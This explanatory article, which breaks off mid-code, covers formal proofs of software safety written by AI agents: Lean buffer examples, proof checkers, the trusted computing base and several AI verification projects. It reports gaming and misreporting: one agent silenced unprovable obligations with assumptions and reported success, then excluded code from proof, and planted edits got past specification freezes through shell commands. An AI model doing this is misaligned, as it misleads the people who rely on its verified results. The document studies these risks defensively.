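# Trusting AI-generated formal proofs of software safety properties before independent checking is complete

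## What a machine-checked proof of a safety property is

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, with enough detail that a computer program can confirm that each step follows from the rules of a fixed logic. A theorem about software concerns every run of a program, so its proof can cover all possible inputs, including those that nobody has tested.

For most of its history, formal proof of software took too much work for general use. The seL4 operating system kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that it behaves as specified took around 165,000 lines, according to Donaldson (2026), a software-testing researcher at Imperial College London. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, have reduced that work. Donaldson argues that formal proof suits them unusually well because an ordinary program can check what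 they write, so nobody has to trust the model. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, zoep (2026) says the user still has to trust the proof checker and the specification, which is the formal statement of what the software should do.

### Safety properties

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens in any run of a program, such as that the program never reads outside a buffer or never divides by zero. The term goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which defines a safety property as one stating "that something will not happen". Lamport contrasted it with a liveness property, which states that something must happen, such as that a program terminates if its input is correct. He later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

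When a run of a program violates a safety property, an engineer can point to the step where it happened. A violation of a liveness property has no such step, because the awaited event might still happen. But a program can satisfy a safety property and still be useless. For example, Lamport classes partial correctness as a safety property. It means that a program cannot stop with the wrong output, so a program that never stops satisfies it.

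The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition that holds throughout every run. In Lamport's worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them, and another takes them out. The bad events are a write to a full buffer and a read from an empty one, so the number of messages *n* has to stay between 0 and *b*. The proof attaches a condition to each point in the two programs, then shows that the conditions hold at the start and that any single step from a state that satisfies them leads to another state that satisfies them. It follows, without enumerating the runs, that no run can reach a bad state, however long it lasts and however the two processes interleave. The hard part is finding conditions strong enough that every step preserves them. Donaldson counts such invariants among the things language models now produce well and people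 struggle with.

### A function that reads one item of a buffer

Suppose a function receives a buffer of bytes and a number `i`, and returns item `i`. Items count from zero, so a buffer of size 4 has items 0 to 3, and item 4 is already outside. In the C language an unchecked read at that position may return whatever lies next in memory or crash the program, and many security holes begin this way. Here is the function in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (software in which people write and check formal proofs):

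```
inductive Outcome where
  | value (b : UInt8)    -- the byte at position i
  | refused              -- no read takes place
  | outOfRange           -- a read outside the buffer: the bad event

def rawRead (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat) : Outcome :=
  if h : i < buf.size then .value buf[i] else .outOfRange

def readItem (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat) : Outcome :=
  if i < buf.size then rawRead buf i else .refused
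```

The code under examination is `readItem`. The other two definitions are a small program model, a mathematical description of the world in which the code runs. `rawRead` stands for memory that performs any read without checking it first, and `Outcome` lists what can come of a call. The safety property and its proof follow:

```
theorem readItem_safe (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat) :
    readItem buf i ≠ .outOfRange := by
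  by_cases h : i < buf.size
  · simp [readItem, rawRead, h]   -- in range: the read yields a value
  · simp [readItem, h]            -- out of range: no read takes place
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that, for every buffer and every natural number `i`, the outcome of `readItem` is not `outOfRange`. The rest is the proof. `by_cases` splits it into two cases, according to whether `i` is less than the buffer's size, and in each case `simp` unfolds the definitions and simplifies until nothing remains to be proved. Together, the two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible values of `i`. The proof doesn't need an invariant because the function has no loop.

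Lean programmers seldom write this particular theorem, because the language already requires a proof that `i` is less than `xs.size` for every array access `xs[i]`. The proof is checked at compile time, so the running program needs no check, as the Lean documentation explains. Lean's *Interlude* gives an example in which code that takes the fourth element of a list that is too short does not compile, and the error message reports a failure to prove the index valid. C and machine code do not require this proof. For programs in those languages, someone first has to write a model like `rawRead`, usually a far bigger one, and then state the theorem about it.

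### From source text to verdict

Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what happens to such a file. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator, the main part of the front end, then fills in everything the author left implicit and translates the result into a much simpler core language. Commands such as `by_cases` and `simp`, known as tactics, run at this stage. What comes out is a proof object, an explicit construction with every logical step in place. For the buffer theorem it has roughly this shape, with most of the detail cut:

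```
fun (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat) =>
  Decidable.byCases
    (fun (h : i < buf.size)   => ...)   -- evidence for the first case
    (fun (h : ¬ i < buf.size) => ...)   -- evidence for the second case
```

The proof object is a function that takes any buffer and any number and returns evidence that a call with those inputs does not end out of range. The function's type is the theorem, so checking a proof means checking a type, much as a compiler checks that nobody passes text to a function that expects a number. Rocq's *Core language* describes the same approach in Rocq, the older proof assistant formerly called Coq.

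A program called the kernel does this checking. It takes the proof object and the statement, confirms that each piece has the type that the surrounding piece requires, and accepts or rejects the whole. It does not search for proofs or need the tactics that built the object. Dvořák (2025) opened a forum thread, *Trusted codebase size*, to find out how large the kernel is. Floris van Doorn tentatively put it at 20,000 lines of code, compared with 6,000 to 8,000 for separately written checkers of Lean proofs.

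This division of labour is why the front end can be large and complex without having to be trusted. If a bug in `simp` produced an invalid proof of the second case, the kernel would reject the proof object. Bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness, as the Lean documentation points out. But the front end also translates the definitions and the statement, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation matches what the author meant. Nowak (2025) asked Lean's users and developers about this in *Is elaboration part of trusted code?*. Henrik Böving, who works on Lean, answered that a mistranslated statement would almost certainly fail to type-check or not be provable by the intended proof, though anyone who wants complete certainty has to read the translated version. Another participant, Michael Gehlke, objected that a translation which slightly narrowed a statement could exclude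 exactly the counterexamples that make it false. The replies called this very unlikely. That is probably right for accidental mistranslations, but the replies relied on experience, and nobody in the thread produced a measurement.

A kernel's acceptance is also conditional, because it means only that the theorem follows from the axioms, the statements that the proof assumes without proving. Lean proofs routinely use three standard axioms, which the Lean manual calls benign, and authors can declare more. If an author added an axiom that every index lies inside every buffer, `readItem_safe` would follow at once and the kernel would correctly accept it. But that axiom is false for an empty buffer, so any statement could be proved from it.

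Placeholders work through the same mechanism. An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in Lean, or `Admitted` in Rocq, and continue with the rest of the file. `sorry` relies on a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which yields a proof of any statement. If the second case of the buffer proof contained a `sorry`, Lean would flag that theorem, but a later theorem built on it would still get the editor's double check mark, because the mark covers only the theorem next to it. Listing the axioms that the later theorem depends on would reveal the gap, because the list would include `sorryAx`.

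### Proofs from untrusted authors

A proof assistant is a large program, and large programs have bugs, so its own report of success is weak evidence to a sceptic. The standard remedy is the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who designed the proof language Automath in 1967. As defined by Barendregt and Wiedijk in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, a system meets the criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs, which requires the system to store each proof in full. According to Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, the main attraction is that somebody who absolutely distrusts a proof can write the checker. That person then relies only on their own program and the logic.

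Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, explains that a reader who has a simple checker they understand and believe in can skip the proof. They still have to read the statement, the assumptions that remain open, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or through other definitions. In the buffer example, the reader has to read one theorem line and three definitions. They can skip the tactic lines below the statement, no matter how many there are.

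At about the same time, George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to code from untrusted sources. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* describes the case of an operating system asked to run such a binary. Under their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the user of the code publishes a safety policy specifying which operations are permitted and under what conditions. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that the binary obeys the policy. The user checks the proof once, before the first run, and then runs the program at full speed without run-time checks.

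The scheme needs something that ties the proof to the code, or a producer could attach a correct proof about some other program. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* uses a verification condition, a logical formula that a simple procedure computes from the machine instructions. For an instruction that loads from memory, for instance, the formula requires that the program be allowed to read the address. The producer computes the formula to prove it, and the user computes it to check that the attached proof is a proof of this formula. If someone tampers with the code or the proof along the way, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the code is still safe. The user relies on neither cryptographic signatures nor the producer's reputation, but has to trust the policy and the program that validates proofs.

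An AI system can replace the producer in this scheme without changing the logic, but the proof often arrives in a different form. Necula's proofs are inert data, whereas a Lean proof usually comes as source files, and building them runs the producer's code, which can perform arbitrary actions on the machine. The Lean manual therefore recommends the same checks for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for malicious ones.

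Some proof assistants do not store proofs. Robin Milner's Stanford LCF, a proof assistant from 1972, ran on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte of memory, and proof objects filled it. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the system carry out each step and keep only the resulting theorem. The programming language provides the safeguard by making "theorem" a protected data type. Only the axioms and inference rules, which make up the kernel, can create a value of that type. A faulty tactic may fail or prove a theorem other than the intended one, but it cannot create a theorem without the kernel. In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel trace the widely used assistant Isabelle/HOL to this design.

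Lean and Rocq can supply a proof object for a second program to check. Milner's design produces no such object, so rechecking a proof means rerunning the author's script and trusting the kernel that runs it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) nonetheless considers proof objects a useless burden. Paulson wrote this after a false proof had passed both Lean's kernel and an independent one, and knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Paulson also argues that logics with proof objects require more machinery in the kernel, where mistakes do the most harm. The Lean project, by contrast, argues in Lean (2026) that independent kernels are useful because disagreements between them expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

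Paulson's point about the record deserves weight, but rare soundness bugs and infrequent use of a second checker would also produce a short list of catches. The experience reported in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) falls between the two positions. Carneiro wrote a second checker for Lean and began to prove it correct. That attempt at verification, rather than a disagreement between two checkers about someone's proof, revealed one soundness bug.

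### Verifiers that rest on a solver

Other tools need no proof script. In Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (for a subset of Ada), the programmer annotates the code with the conditions that hold when a function starts, when it ends, and on each pass through a loop. The tool turns these into verification conditions, much as Necula's scheme does, and sends them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. For the buffer read, the formula combines "`i` passed the test" with "`i` is not less than the size". The solver reports that no values satisfy both, and the tool marks the function as verified.

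Normally no kernel checks a proof object afterwards, so the user has to trust both the solver, a large and heavily optimised program, and the translation that produced the formula. Practitioners complain more often about brittleness. Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can make a previously successful proof fail or time out, and Amazon Web Services has reported verified production code that stopped verifying after small and seemingly unrelated edits. Leonardo de Moura, who created the solver Z3, started the Lean project in 2013 after this kind of trouble with whole-program proofs. Brittleness wastes time, but it does not certify unsafe code, since the tool merely fails to give a verdict. A solver that wrongly reports "no counterexample" is worse for the recipient, because there is usually no proof object that a second party could examine.

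### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish its stated property. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues) lists three parts for proof-carrying code: the logic, the formal definition of "safe", and the checker. In the paper's report version, these total fewer than 2,700 lines of code. The list doesn't include a compiler because the proofs are about the machine code itself. `readItem_safe` is a theorem about source code, so its list is longer.

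| Layer | In the buffer example | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | `readItem_safe`, `readItem`, `rawRead`, `Outcome` | The theorem is true, but of something the user did not ask about |
| Program model | `rawRead` as a picture of memory, `buf.size` as the real length | The real program can do things that the model leaves out |
| Logic and axioms | Lean's core logic and its standard axioms | A contradiction makes every statement provable |
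| Front end, for the statement only | Translation of the theorem line and definitions, and their display on screen | The kernel checks a different theorem from the one the reader saw |
| Kernel | Lean's own kernel, or a separate checker | A bad proof object passes |
| Machine that runs the check | Operating system, processor, and the compiler that built the kernel | The reported verdict may not be the one the kernel's code should give |
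| Compiler and runtime of the finished program | Lean's compiler and the C++ code that supports running programs | The executable departs from the source that the proof covers |

Pollack worried least about the hardware and the operating system, because they are interchangeable. Anyone can rebuild a checker with another compiler and run it on another processor, and Pollack thought it would be "incredible" for independent platforms to make the same mistake. But a bug in the checker's own source code remains on every platform. The bottom row of the table is easier to overlook. In April 2026, kirancodes had an AI agent run more than 105 million test inputs through a Lean-verified compression library and found a fault in Lean's C++ runtime, which lies beneath everything the proof covered.

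### Three separate questions

Pollack divided belief in a formal proof into two problems, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?". A machine can answer the former. It cannot answer the latter, since that means comparing a formula with an informal intention. And because the machine's answer comes from a program, the program's own correctness is a further matter. A recipient therefore has three things to establish:

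- whether the proof is valid, meaning that every step follows by the rules of the logic from the permitted axioms;
- whether the statement is adequate, meaning that it and the program model capture what the user needs to be true of the real system;
- whether the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false.

The buffer proof could fail on any one of these and pass on the others. If its second case contained a `sorry`, the proof would be invalid, even with an adequate statement and a sound kernel. If another thread of the real program can shrink the buffer between the test and the read, the program can still read out of range despite a valid proof and a sound kernel, because the model has no other threads. If the kernel had a soundness bug, it could accept an invalid proof of exactly the statement the user wanted. Adequacy is the only one of these questions that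 people can work on before any checker has run, because it depends on the statement, the definitions and the real system, not on the proof.

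## How AI systems write these proofs

An AI system that writes a proof runs the proof checker many times before anyone else sees the result. The system is usually an agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and read their output. It writes part of a proof, runs the checker, and uses the error message to decide what to change. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that nonsense from the model does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. This is true of proof steps, but agents often also edit the code, its annotations and sometimes the statement being proved. A bad edit to any of these can make the checker accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended safety property.

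### The production loop

Work on a proof starts with a target, such as a function, a compiled program or a whole operating system, and a statement to prove about it. In some projects people write the statement, and in others the agent writes it from a published standard and a person reviews it. A program can also derive the statement from existing material. *lf-lean*, from the verification-tools company Theorem, describes a generator called rocq-dove that is used in translating Rocq code into Lean. From any Rocq source, rocq-dove produces the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, then grades the model's translations and proofs against it. The model therefore cannot make a hard task easier by weakening the theorem.

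The agent then breaks the proof into lemmas, smaller theorems that it proves separately and combines later. For code with loops, it also has to propose invariants. It then runs the checker. When a proof assistant rejects a step, it usually shows the proof state, which consists of the facts available at that point and the remaining goal. A tool based on an SMT solver reports the condition it could not prove, often with a counterexample. The agent repairs the proof, a lemma or the code, and runs the checker again.

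Suppose the author of `readItem`, the buffer function from the previous section, had written the test as `i ≤ buf.size` where it should be `i < buf.size`. In the case where the test succeeds, the proof would stop at roughly this state:

```
buf : Array UInt8
i   : Nat
h   : i ≤ buf.size      -- the fact available here
⊢ i < buf.size          -- the remaining goal
```

No tactic can finish the proof from here, because the goal does not follow from the fact. In a buffer of size 4, `i = 4` satisfies the fact but violates the goal. A call with those values reads outside the buffer, so the code has a bug, and the proof state gives the input that triggers it.

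### What a stuck proof can mean

The same state can also arise when the whole program is safe. If every caller checks the index first, the function never receives `i = 4`, and the proof lacks only that fact. The agent could prove the fact as a lemma about the callers. It could also add it to the theorem statement as an assumption, but that changes the theorem's meaning, so a person has to review it again.

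*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK and had to sort each unproved check by its cause. The code might be wrong, the prover might have reached its limits, or the annotations might be incomplete. Incomplete annotations could have a loop invariant that is too weak, or could lack a contract (the conditions at a function's start and end) or a frame condition (what a piece of code leaves unchanged). The agents tried easy repairs, such as a tighter type or a more exact precondition, before giving the solvers more resources, because a longer search doesn't help when a necessary fact is missing.

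Sometimes an obligation is true but the solver cannot prove it. In Philipp's project, this happened with an indexing lemma in ML-KEM, a post-quantum encryption standard, and with an identity about rearranging bits in the AES cipher. The agent proved both in Isabelle.

Attempting a proof can reveal bugs even if the attempt never reaches the final theorem. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs describes how its staff found a bug in the Monad blockchain's rules for account balances while modelling the rules in Rocq and trying to prove a property of them, before an implementation existed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case with much less human input, in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had a model formalise the company's agent software in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a specification language. A couple of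 short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but point out that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

### What unfinished output contains

An agent working on a large proof often leaves gaps so that it can test the overall structure before filling in the details. The files can therefore compile long before the proof is complete.

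| Content | Example | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | `sorry` in Lean, `Admitted` in Rocq | The checker accepts the theorem and whatever builds on it, and the gap shows up in the list of axioms |
| Extra axiom or assumption | `Axiom` in Rocq, `pragma Assume` in SPARK | The tool treats the assumed fact as true |
| Excluded code | `SPARK_Mode => Off` | The tool does not examine that code |
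| Timeout | A solver or tactic reaches its time limit | There is no verdict either way |

A timeout is visible as a failure, but the other entries let the run finish, so they can remain in work that an agent presents as complete. This happened in the first round of Philipp's work on ML-KEM. The agent could not prove some obligations, silenced them with `pragma Assume`, and reported success. Human review caught it. Philipp added a rule against the practice to the agent's instructions, and the agent then began excluding code from proof in many places. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that handles network sockets, is legitimately outside what SPARK can model.

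Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the opposite experience. As far as the company could tell, Claude Opus never quietly introduced an axiom or took another shortcut. When a mistake in the trusted definitions had weakened a theorem, the model proved the stronger version that the accompanying paper claimed. Each report covers one team's work, so together they show only that agents sometimes, but not always, take such shortcuts. A recipient does not need to guess which kind of agent wrote a proof, because these gaps leave traces in the files.

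### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Theorem applied the loop to existing open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says they did this because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, and the standard defences are no longer enough.

Their statements came from fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. Each project supplies a fuzz harness, a small entry point that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the pipeline, which they call OSS-Verify, turns a harness into a theorem:

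1. The pipeline compiles the library and the harness into a single executable for RISC-V, an open processor design. It includes sanitizers, extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. It combines the executable with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
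3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent runs into a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new statement for the patched executable, and the agent proves that one.

The project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). The lower figure fits better with a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), which gives about 600,000 lines of Rocq for an executable of 18,000 instructions.

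The proof for 391 lines of C in cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, is about 630,000 lines long. That is roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 19 in the hand-written seL4 proof. Part of the difference is probably because the proof covers the compiled executable, which also contains the sanitizer checks and any supporting library code. Proof length also matters less to an agent than to a person.

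While writing the proofs, the agent found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, now listed as CVE-2026-56132. In an experiment with seven planted bugs, random tests missed five. Seven is a small sample, but random tests can miss any bug that only rare inputs trigger, whereas a theorem that no input crashes the program is false if even one rare input does.

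An agent that can change the code may remove functionality, because that is the easiest way to make a program safe. The pipeline therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit.

The amount of computing the method needs limits how widely it can be used. Lim and colleagues say the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, has to come down. They suggest reusing proofs for components that several libraries share.

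The project's proofs also covered more than crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the RFC 1950 standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language's behaviour. The project compared this interpreter with CPython, the standard Python interpreter, by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

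### What the theorems cover

The no-crash theorems hold under these conditions:

- The program is the harness compiled together with its library, so the proof covers only the library calls that the harness makes.
- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs in a single thread.
- The executable is static, which means that it loads no other libraries while it runs.
- The program has a fixed memory budget.
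- The processor and the operating system behave as the models of RISC-V and Linux describe.

Within these limits, the theorem guarantees that for every input, every response that the model of Linux allows and every memory layout, the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. This is stronger than a pure safety property because it also requires the program to terminate. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. A proof that such a harness never fails establishes that property too. The producer can raise the 64 MB limit but must then prove the new statement.

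The recipient usually runs a different build from the one the proof covers, because most computers have x86 or ARM processors and released software normally leaves out the sanitizers. For these users, the theorem is good evidence about the library's source code but not a proof about the file on their machine. A user of the original library also needs to know whether the proof concerns a patched version.

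Lim and colleagues, who work on fuzzing at the National University of Singapore, object most to the first condition. They built a small library that reads a stream in pieces. Its read function limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of the number of bytes left. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof that this never crashes is correct. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. Reading twice is normal use of such a library, so the bug would affect ordinary programs.

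The example shows that a library can be labeled "verified" even when its theorem proves less than the label suggests. Because the example is invented, it does not show how often the 123 libraries contain such bugs. To close the gap between label and theorem, Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that cover every legal sequence of calls, and they have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. Proofs for these harnesses are harder because they must handle sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

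### How much people still contribute

Deriving the theorem statement from an existing test removes most of the human design work. That was not possible for xv6, the small Unix-like operating system kernel that *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) targets. Zeldovich also contributed to the Anthropic project. xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, while devices write to memory and interrupts arrive at any moment. The single-threaded model behind the fuzz-test theorems leaves all of this out.

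The MachCSL framework extends a logic for concurrent programs down to the individual steps inside a RISC-V instruction, and also models power failures. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof, which also covers the user programs running on the kernel, takes about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is more than 180 lines per kernel instruction, compared with about 33 in OpenNET's figures for the fuzz-test proofs, although the xv6 total includes more than the kernel proof.

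The work took 102 days, including developing the framework. Claude Code wrote the proofs and intermediate specifications, but the researchers planned the work in detail and were heavily involved in designing the layers between hardware and kernel. Their prompts were about three times as long as the text of their paper. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel, and one bug in the official RISC-V model, which is part of the trusted computing base.

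One of the final theorems is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the system in an emulator to check that it produces output. The theorems do not establish that processes make progress or that one process cannot learn another's data.

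Philipp's SPARK project required less design and gave weaker guarantees for most of its code. The agents, first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, wrote cryptography, network protocols and a messaging client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and SPARK's prover, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 of its proof obligations. More than 5,000 of those belong to a hash map that a person wrote. GNATprove showed that a few components, including the hash functions and AES, compute the intended function. For every post-quantum scheme and protocol, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads. Finding other errors required testing, which caught an encoding error in the FrodoKEM scheme.

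The human supervisor of these agents gave high-level direction and reviewed specifications but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. Three of the components took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, Philipp compares about six hours of supervision with six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand, a ratio of about 40. Counting review and the time spent preparing the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp describes this single comparison as illustrative.

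### Success rates on existing proofs

These projects report what their agents eventually completed. To measure how often an AI system succeeds on a given theorem, researchers remove the proofs from a finished verification project and ask the system to write them again. Success rates started low but have risen quickly. GPT-4 proved only 20% of a set of relatively easy theorems from seL4, although nearly 40% of them have one-line proofs. On a harder set of 1,077 theorems, two smaller models with special training each proved at most 88 (about 8%).

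*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate on that harder benchmark to as much as 77.6%. Its system searches a tree of proof states for a complete proof. A small language model, trained on pairs of states and next steps from existing proofs, suggests several steps, and Isabelle tries each one. If Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries to repair it using a set of rules. It then uses two other tools to look for counterexamples to the remaining goals, and discards any state in which they find one. The search continues from the most promising state left. If it gets stuck, the system passes the goal to Isabelle's automatic prover.

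The counterexample tools deal with the problem in the buffer example by letting the system abandon a branch when its goal is false. The original theorem may still be true, because the model may have chosen a bad step earlier in the proof.

He and colleagues also gave a seL4 theorem with a three-step human proof to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two general models from late 2025. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused a tactic specific to this kind of verification and cited lemmas that do not exist. The agents of 2026 have since completed much larger proofs, so this result is weak evidence about current models. But a checker catches errors like these at once, so they waste the producer's time without endangering the recipient.

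The 77.6% success rate measures how often the search produced a proof that Isabelle accepted, not the chance that a finished proof is valid. The benchmark supplies correct statements and a mature library of lemmas, which a new project has to create.

### Checking time and memory

An agent has to run the proof checker to find out whether a step works, so a slow checker slows the whole process. Language models wrote most of the proofs for libshrincs, a C library for part of a post-quantum signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin. At first, a model had to recompile a whole file after each change, which the developers measured at about 85 seconds for one of the larger files. A server that let the model check individual steps of a theorem reduced the wait to seconds.

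Memory was the other limit. The agents developed the security proof on a machine with 64 GB of memory, which was often only enough for one of them to run Rocq at a time. The choice of model also mattered. One model spent about two weeks on the proof without progress, while another made substantial progress in two days.

Checking the finished library takes far less time than writing it did. A laptop running 20 jobs in parallel checks its roughly 22,300 lines of proof in about four minutes, using 14.5 GB of memory. If time grew in proportion to length, a 600,000-line proof would take just under two hours, and 180 million lines would take about three weeks. The real figures could be very different, since some proof steps take thousands of times longer than others. Still, the estimate suggests why a recipient might have a proof for days or weeks before an independent check of a large collection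 ends.

### What the producer has already checked

Because the checker is part of the proof-writing loop, an AI-written proof presented as finished has normally passed it at least once. This check, which the proof's producer runs on their own machines, is called the producer's run. In an independent check, someone else runs the checker from the source files in an environment the producer does not control. "Not independently checked" usually means that the producer's run has passed and nobody has repeated it. That is better than having a proof that no kernel has checked, because the same kernel should give the same result on the same files anywhere.

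How far the producer's run can be trusted depends on what it covered. Quick checks made while the proofs are being written cover only a single step or file, and a later change to a shared definition can break a proof that passed earlier. Only a full build of the final files checks everything together. Even a full build can pass when proofs are missing, as it did when Philipp's agent replaced proofs with assumptions.

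Outsiders can repeat some of these runs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have published their whole proof and the exact version of the kernel it covers. Philipp has published the source code and proof files, and a full run takes hours. Anthropic invited others to verify its results, and EconoTimes lists what it was releasing: proofs for the targets that needed no code changes, statements for the targets it could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. The list does not mention proofs for the patched libraries. Without those files, an outsider who wants to rely on a patched library's theorem has to trust the producer's run.

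## Reviewing the statement, the program model and the assumptions

A recipient can review the statement while the checker is still running, and no checker can do this review for them. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in increasing order. It doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a verifier would rightly accept the proof.

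### A procedure for the review

The reviewer needs the source files and a description of what the software has to do, preferably one written before the proof existed. The review has five steps:

1. Find the main theorem, the one that is supposed to support the producer's claim, and keep a copy of the files it depends on.
2. List every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions.
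3. Restate the theorem in plain words, working only from the formal text.
4. List the preconditions, and list each part of the real system that the program model stands in for, such as memory, the processor or the network.
5. Compare the restatement and both lists with what the user needs.

Sometimes the first step already reveals a problem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses a large release of AI-written mathematics by OpenAI in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, on an algebra conjecture open since 1960, the main Lean theorem was a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

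Keeping a copy of the reviewed statement matters because an agent can change the statement after the review. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write verified programs that check the answers of solvers. The system freezes each specification after review to block later edits by the agents. When Philipp tested this with three planted edits, two got through because the protection covered file-editing tools but not shell commands. Philipp has since closed that gap, but recipients who compare their own copy with the files the checker finally reads do not have to rely on such protection.

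The second step determines how long the review takes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report proofs about the messaging protocol Signal, down to the machine code of its reference implementation. Their agents' proofs rest on a much smaller body of text that people have to trust, and other projects have a similar imbalance:

| Project | Generated or imported code | Text that fixes the meaning of the theorems |
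|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code on Signal | about 6.5 million lines of proof | about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |
| Philipp's solver checkers | about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust | about 5,100 lines of specifications |
| Classification of finite simple groups | more than 250,000 lines of imported Lean | about 5,600 lines of definitions |

The last row is Buzzard's example of a statement that looks short but isn't. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, and its formal statement must define each one. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof does rule out a faulty definition that removes a real group from the list, because the theorem would then be false.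 But a faulty definition that let extra groups in would leave the theorem true and make it easier to prove. Similarly, a proof of a safety property rules out mistakes that make the statement false, but not mistakes that make it too weak.

For `readItem`, the function from the first section, steps 3 and 4 are short. In plain words, the theorem is that no call in the model reads outside the buffer. It has no preconditions. The model treats memory as an array whose size never changes during a call, and it allows the index to be arbitrarily large.

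The fifth step needs someone who knows how people will use the software. Tolmach and Klaus list questions they would have to settle for a queue shared by several threads. Is memory safety enough, or must items also leave in the order they arrived? Can memory allocation fail? Can a function that the queue calls use the queue again before returning? Someone must answer these questions before a prover can start, and a recipient who would have answered them differently has a valid proof that doesn't establish what they need.

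### Three flawed statements about the buffer function

A valid proof can make even the faulty version of the function from the previous section, with `≤` in place of `<`, look safe. The first way is to use preconditions that nothing satisfies:

```
def badRead (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat) : Outcome :=
  if i ≤ buf.size then rawRead buf i else .refused

theorem badRead_safe₁ (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat)
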